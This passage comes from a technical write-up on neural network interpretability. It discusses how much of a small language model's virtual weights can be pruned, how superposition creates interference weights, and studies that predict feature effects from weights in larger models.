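| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The intact model has a loss of 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. Removing 85% of the weights therefore loses only about 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level. The same was true within each family, except for the negative weights from features to logits.

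In a sample of 1,111 weights spread across the effectiveness ranking, the most effective weights were all helpful, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the least effective had almost no effect on the loss. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw size separated helpful from harmful weights less consistently.

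The results suggest that it would be hard to read the whole model from a short list of virtual weights. In the random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights were helpful on average, 12.7% were dead, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful on average. Many of these averages are too close to zero to be sure of the sign, but even the clearly helpful weights make up tens of percent of the total, which is tens of millions of virtual weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, about as many as the model has parameters, performance suffered badly.

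In the sample, the helpful weights' total effect on the loss was about 13 times that of the harmful ones, but most of the helpful weights contribute very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% for 99%. That 2.43% would still be about 8 million weights. These estimates ignore interactions between weights.

Turner and colleagues suspect that ranking the same weights better would not help much, and that progress depends on finding better units than tokens and transcoder features. For example, the model might treat all tokens that end words as a group, so one connection could replace thousands.

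### Why a useless weight can be large

The proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features and the connections between them then have to share directions. In the one-layer model, the 16.8 million direct weights from vocabulary tokens to logits come from multiplying two matrices that together contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each weight independently. A change that strengthens the connection from "IN" to "E" also changes the weights from "IN" to many other tokens. If those tokens are already improbable, training does little to correct the error.

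The resulting irrelevant or harmful connections are the interference weights that researchers suspected in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A small example shows how they arise. Olah and colleagues trained toy models to reproduce a set of features after compressing them into fewer dimensions. With some settings, the features formed regular pentagons, with five directions spaced 72° apart in a plane. If each direction has length one, every feature has these weights:

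| Connection | Weight wanted | Weight obtained |
|---|---|---|
| To itself | 1 | 1 |
| To each of its two neighbours | 0 | 0.31 |
| To each of the other two | 0 | −0.81 |

A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes the unwanted signals when one feature is active at a strength of 1. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, the feature receives 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the bias. The unwanted weights therefore do harm only on some inputs. The weight of −0.81 is nearly as large in magnitude as the useful one.

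To imitate a more complex circuit, Olah and colleagues compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions and trained the model to reproduce a known, sparse set of connections. The real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. When they trained their simpler model twice from different random starts, the real weights were large both times, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two runs. Agreement between separately trained models might help identify real connections, although the interference weights became more regular with longer training.

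These toy models have known connections, so they show clearly that superposition can create interference. The evidence from the language model is less direct: Turner and colleagues infer that interference explains the large "utions" weight because they see no reason for training to make it large if it could be set independently. Comparing models with wider and narrower residual streams would be a more direct test, since wider streams should produce less interference.

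Removing weights one at a time also ignores how they act together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Matryoshka attribution*, using their own version of the 128-feature toy model. They had to keep the compressing matrix fixed to reproduce the original behaviour. Their method learns a score for every weight. At each training step, it chooses a random number $k$, approximately keeps the $k$ highest-scoring weights, suppresses the rest and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

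The learned scores identified the real connections much better than raw size, ERA or TWERA did. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave the toy model a lower loss than keeping all of them, which confirms that interference was raising the loss. However, the toy model was trained to imitate a sparse circuit, and the one-layer language model may not contain a circuit that can be described so simply in terms of tokens and features.

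### From single weights to whole heads

The one-layer study doesn't test composition scores directly, because its model has only one attention layer and no head can read what another head writes. The share of inert edges also can't be inferred from the share of removable weights, because the product of two heads' matrices could consist almost entirely of ineffective connections between features and still contain one connection that the model needs.

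The results support the earlier concern that two heads can score high because of connections that real text never uses. Fisher effectiveness multiplies each squared weight by a factor measured on text, and in the "IN" example this factor varied far more than the weights did.

Interference may be less of a problem for whole heads than for single weights. If it is spread fairly evenly, it raises the scores of most pairs by a similar amount, and comparing each pair with others of its kind removes much of that increase. A falsely high score requires interference concentrated in one pair. How often this happens in trained models is unknown.

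In the one-layer model, a weight into a logit affects the output directly. Weights into features or attention scores generally had less effect. Every head-to-head edge ends inside the model, so its effect also depends on later layers and on the reading head's normalization gain. Turner and colleagues say that their measurements of connections that end inside the model don't scale well to large models. They recommend developing substitutes that need less compute, such as TWERA.

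Weight-only predictions can still work in deep models with normalization. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They normalized each feature's output direction, multiplied it by the model's output matrix, and selected features whose highest-scoring tokens were closely related. They then removed each selected feature on the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of the feature's highest-scoring token. For comparison, they removed another feature from the same layer with a contribution of matched size.

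The selected feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Selected features changed the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features. The weights therefore predicted which token's logit would change, even with many layers and normalization in between.

However, this is a weaker requirement than effectiveness. Removing the weight from "IN" to "utions" would also change the logit of "utions", but it would hardly affect the model's predictions. Liu and Deng chose features with clear top tokens, and they chose prompts on which those features were most active, so their success rate doesn't apply to large weights in general.

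Evidence for connections that end inside a deep model is more modest. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seem to represent green. Inhibiting the first changed the model's answer to "What is the color of grass?" from green to red, while inhibiting the second had no effect. Their connections to later features, ranked by TWERA, explained the difference. The second feature fed mainly into features for hexadecimal colour codes, and inhibiting it changed the answer when the question asked for the hex value of green.

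Goel and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to predict which one would change the model's answer to a prompt. The table shows the average rank of the correct feature, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Information about each feature | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts, and the output tokens it favours | 0.446 |
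| The same texts, and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All of the above | 0.355 |

The connections improved the predictions more than the output tokens did, but the predictions remained poor. The experiment had no condition that ranked connections by raw virtual weight, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting the weights with activation data.

Another approach is to train models with fewer connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which most weights are zero. At the same loss on a task, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models. But making the weights sparser without adding parameters reduced the models' capabilities. Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which the small circuits did not always reflect how the model computed its answers.
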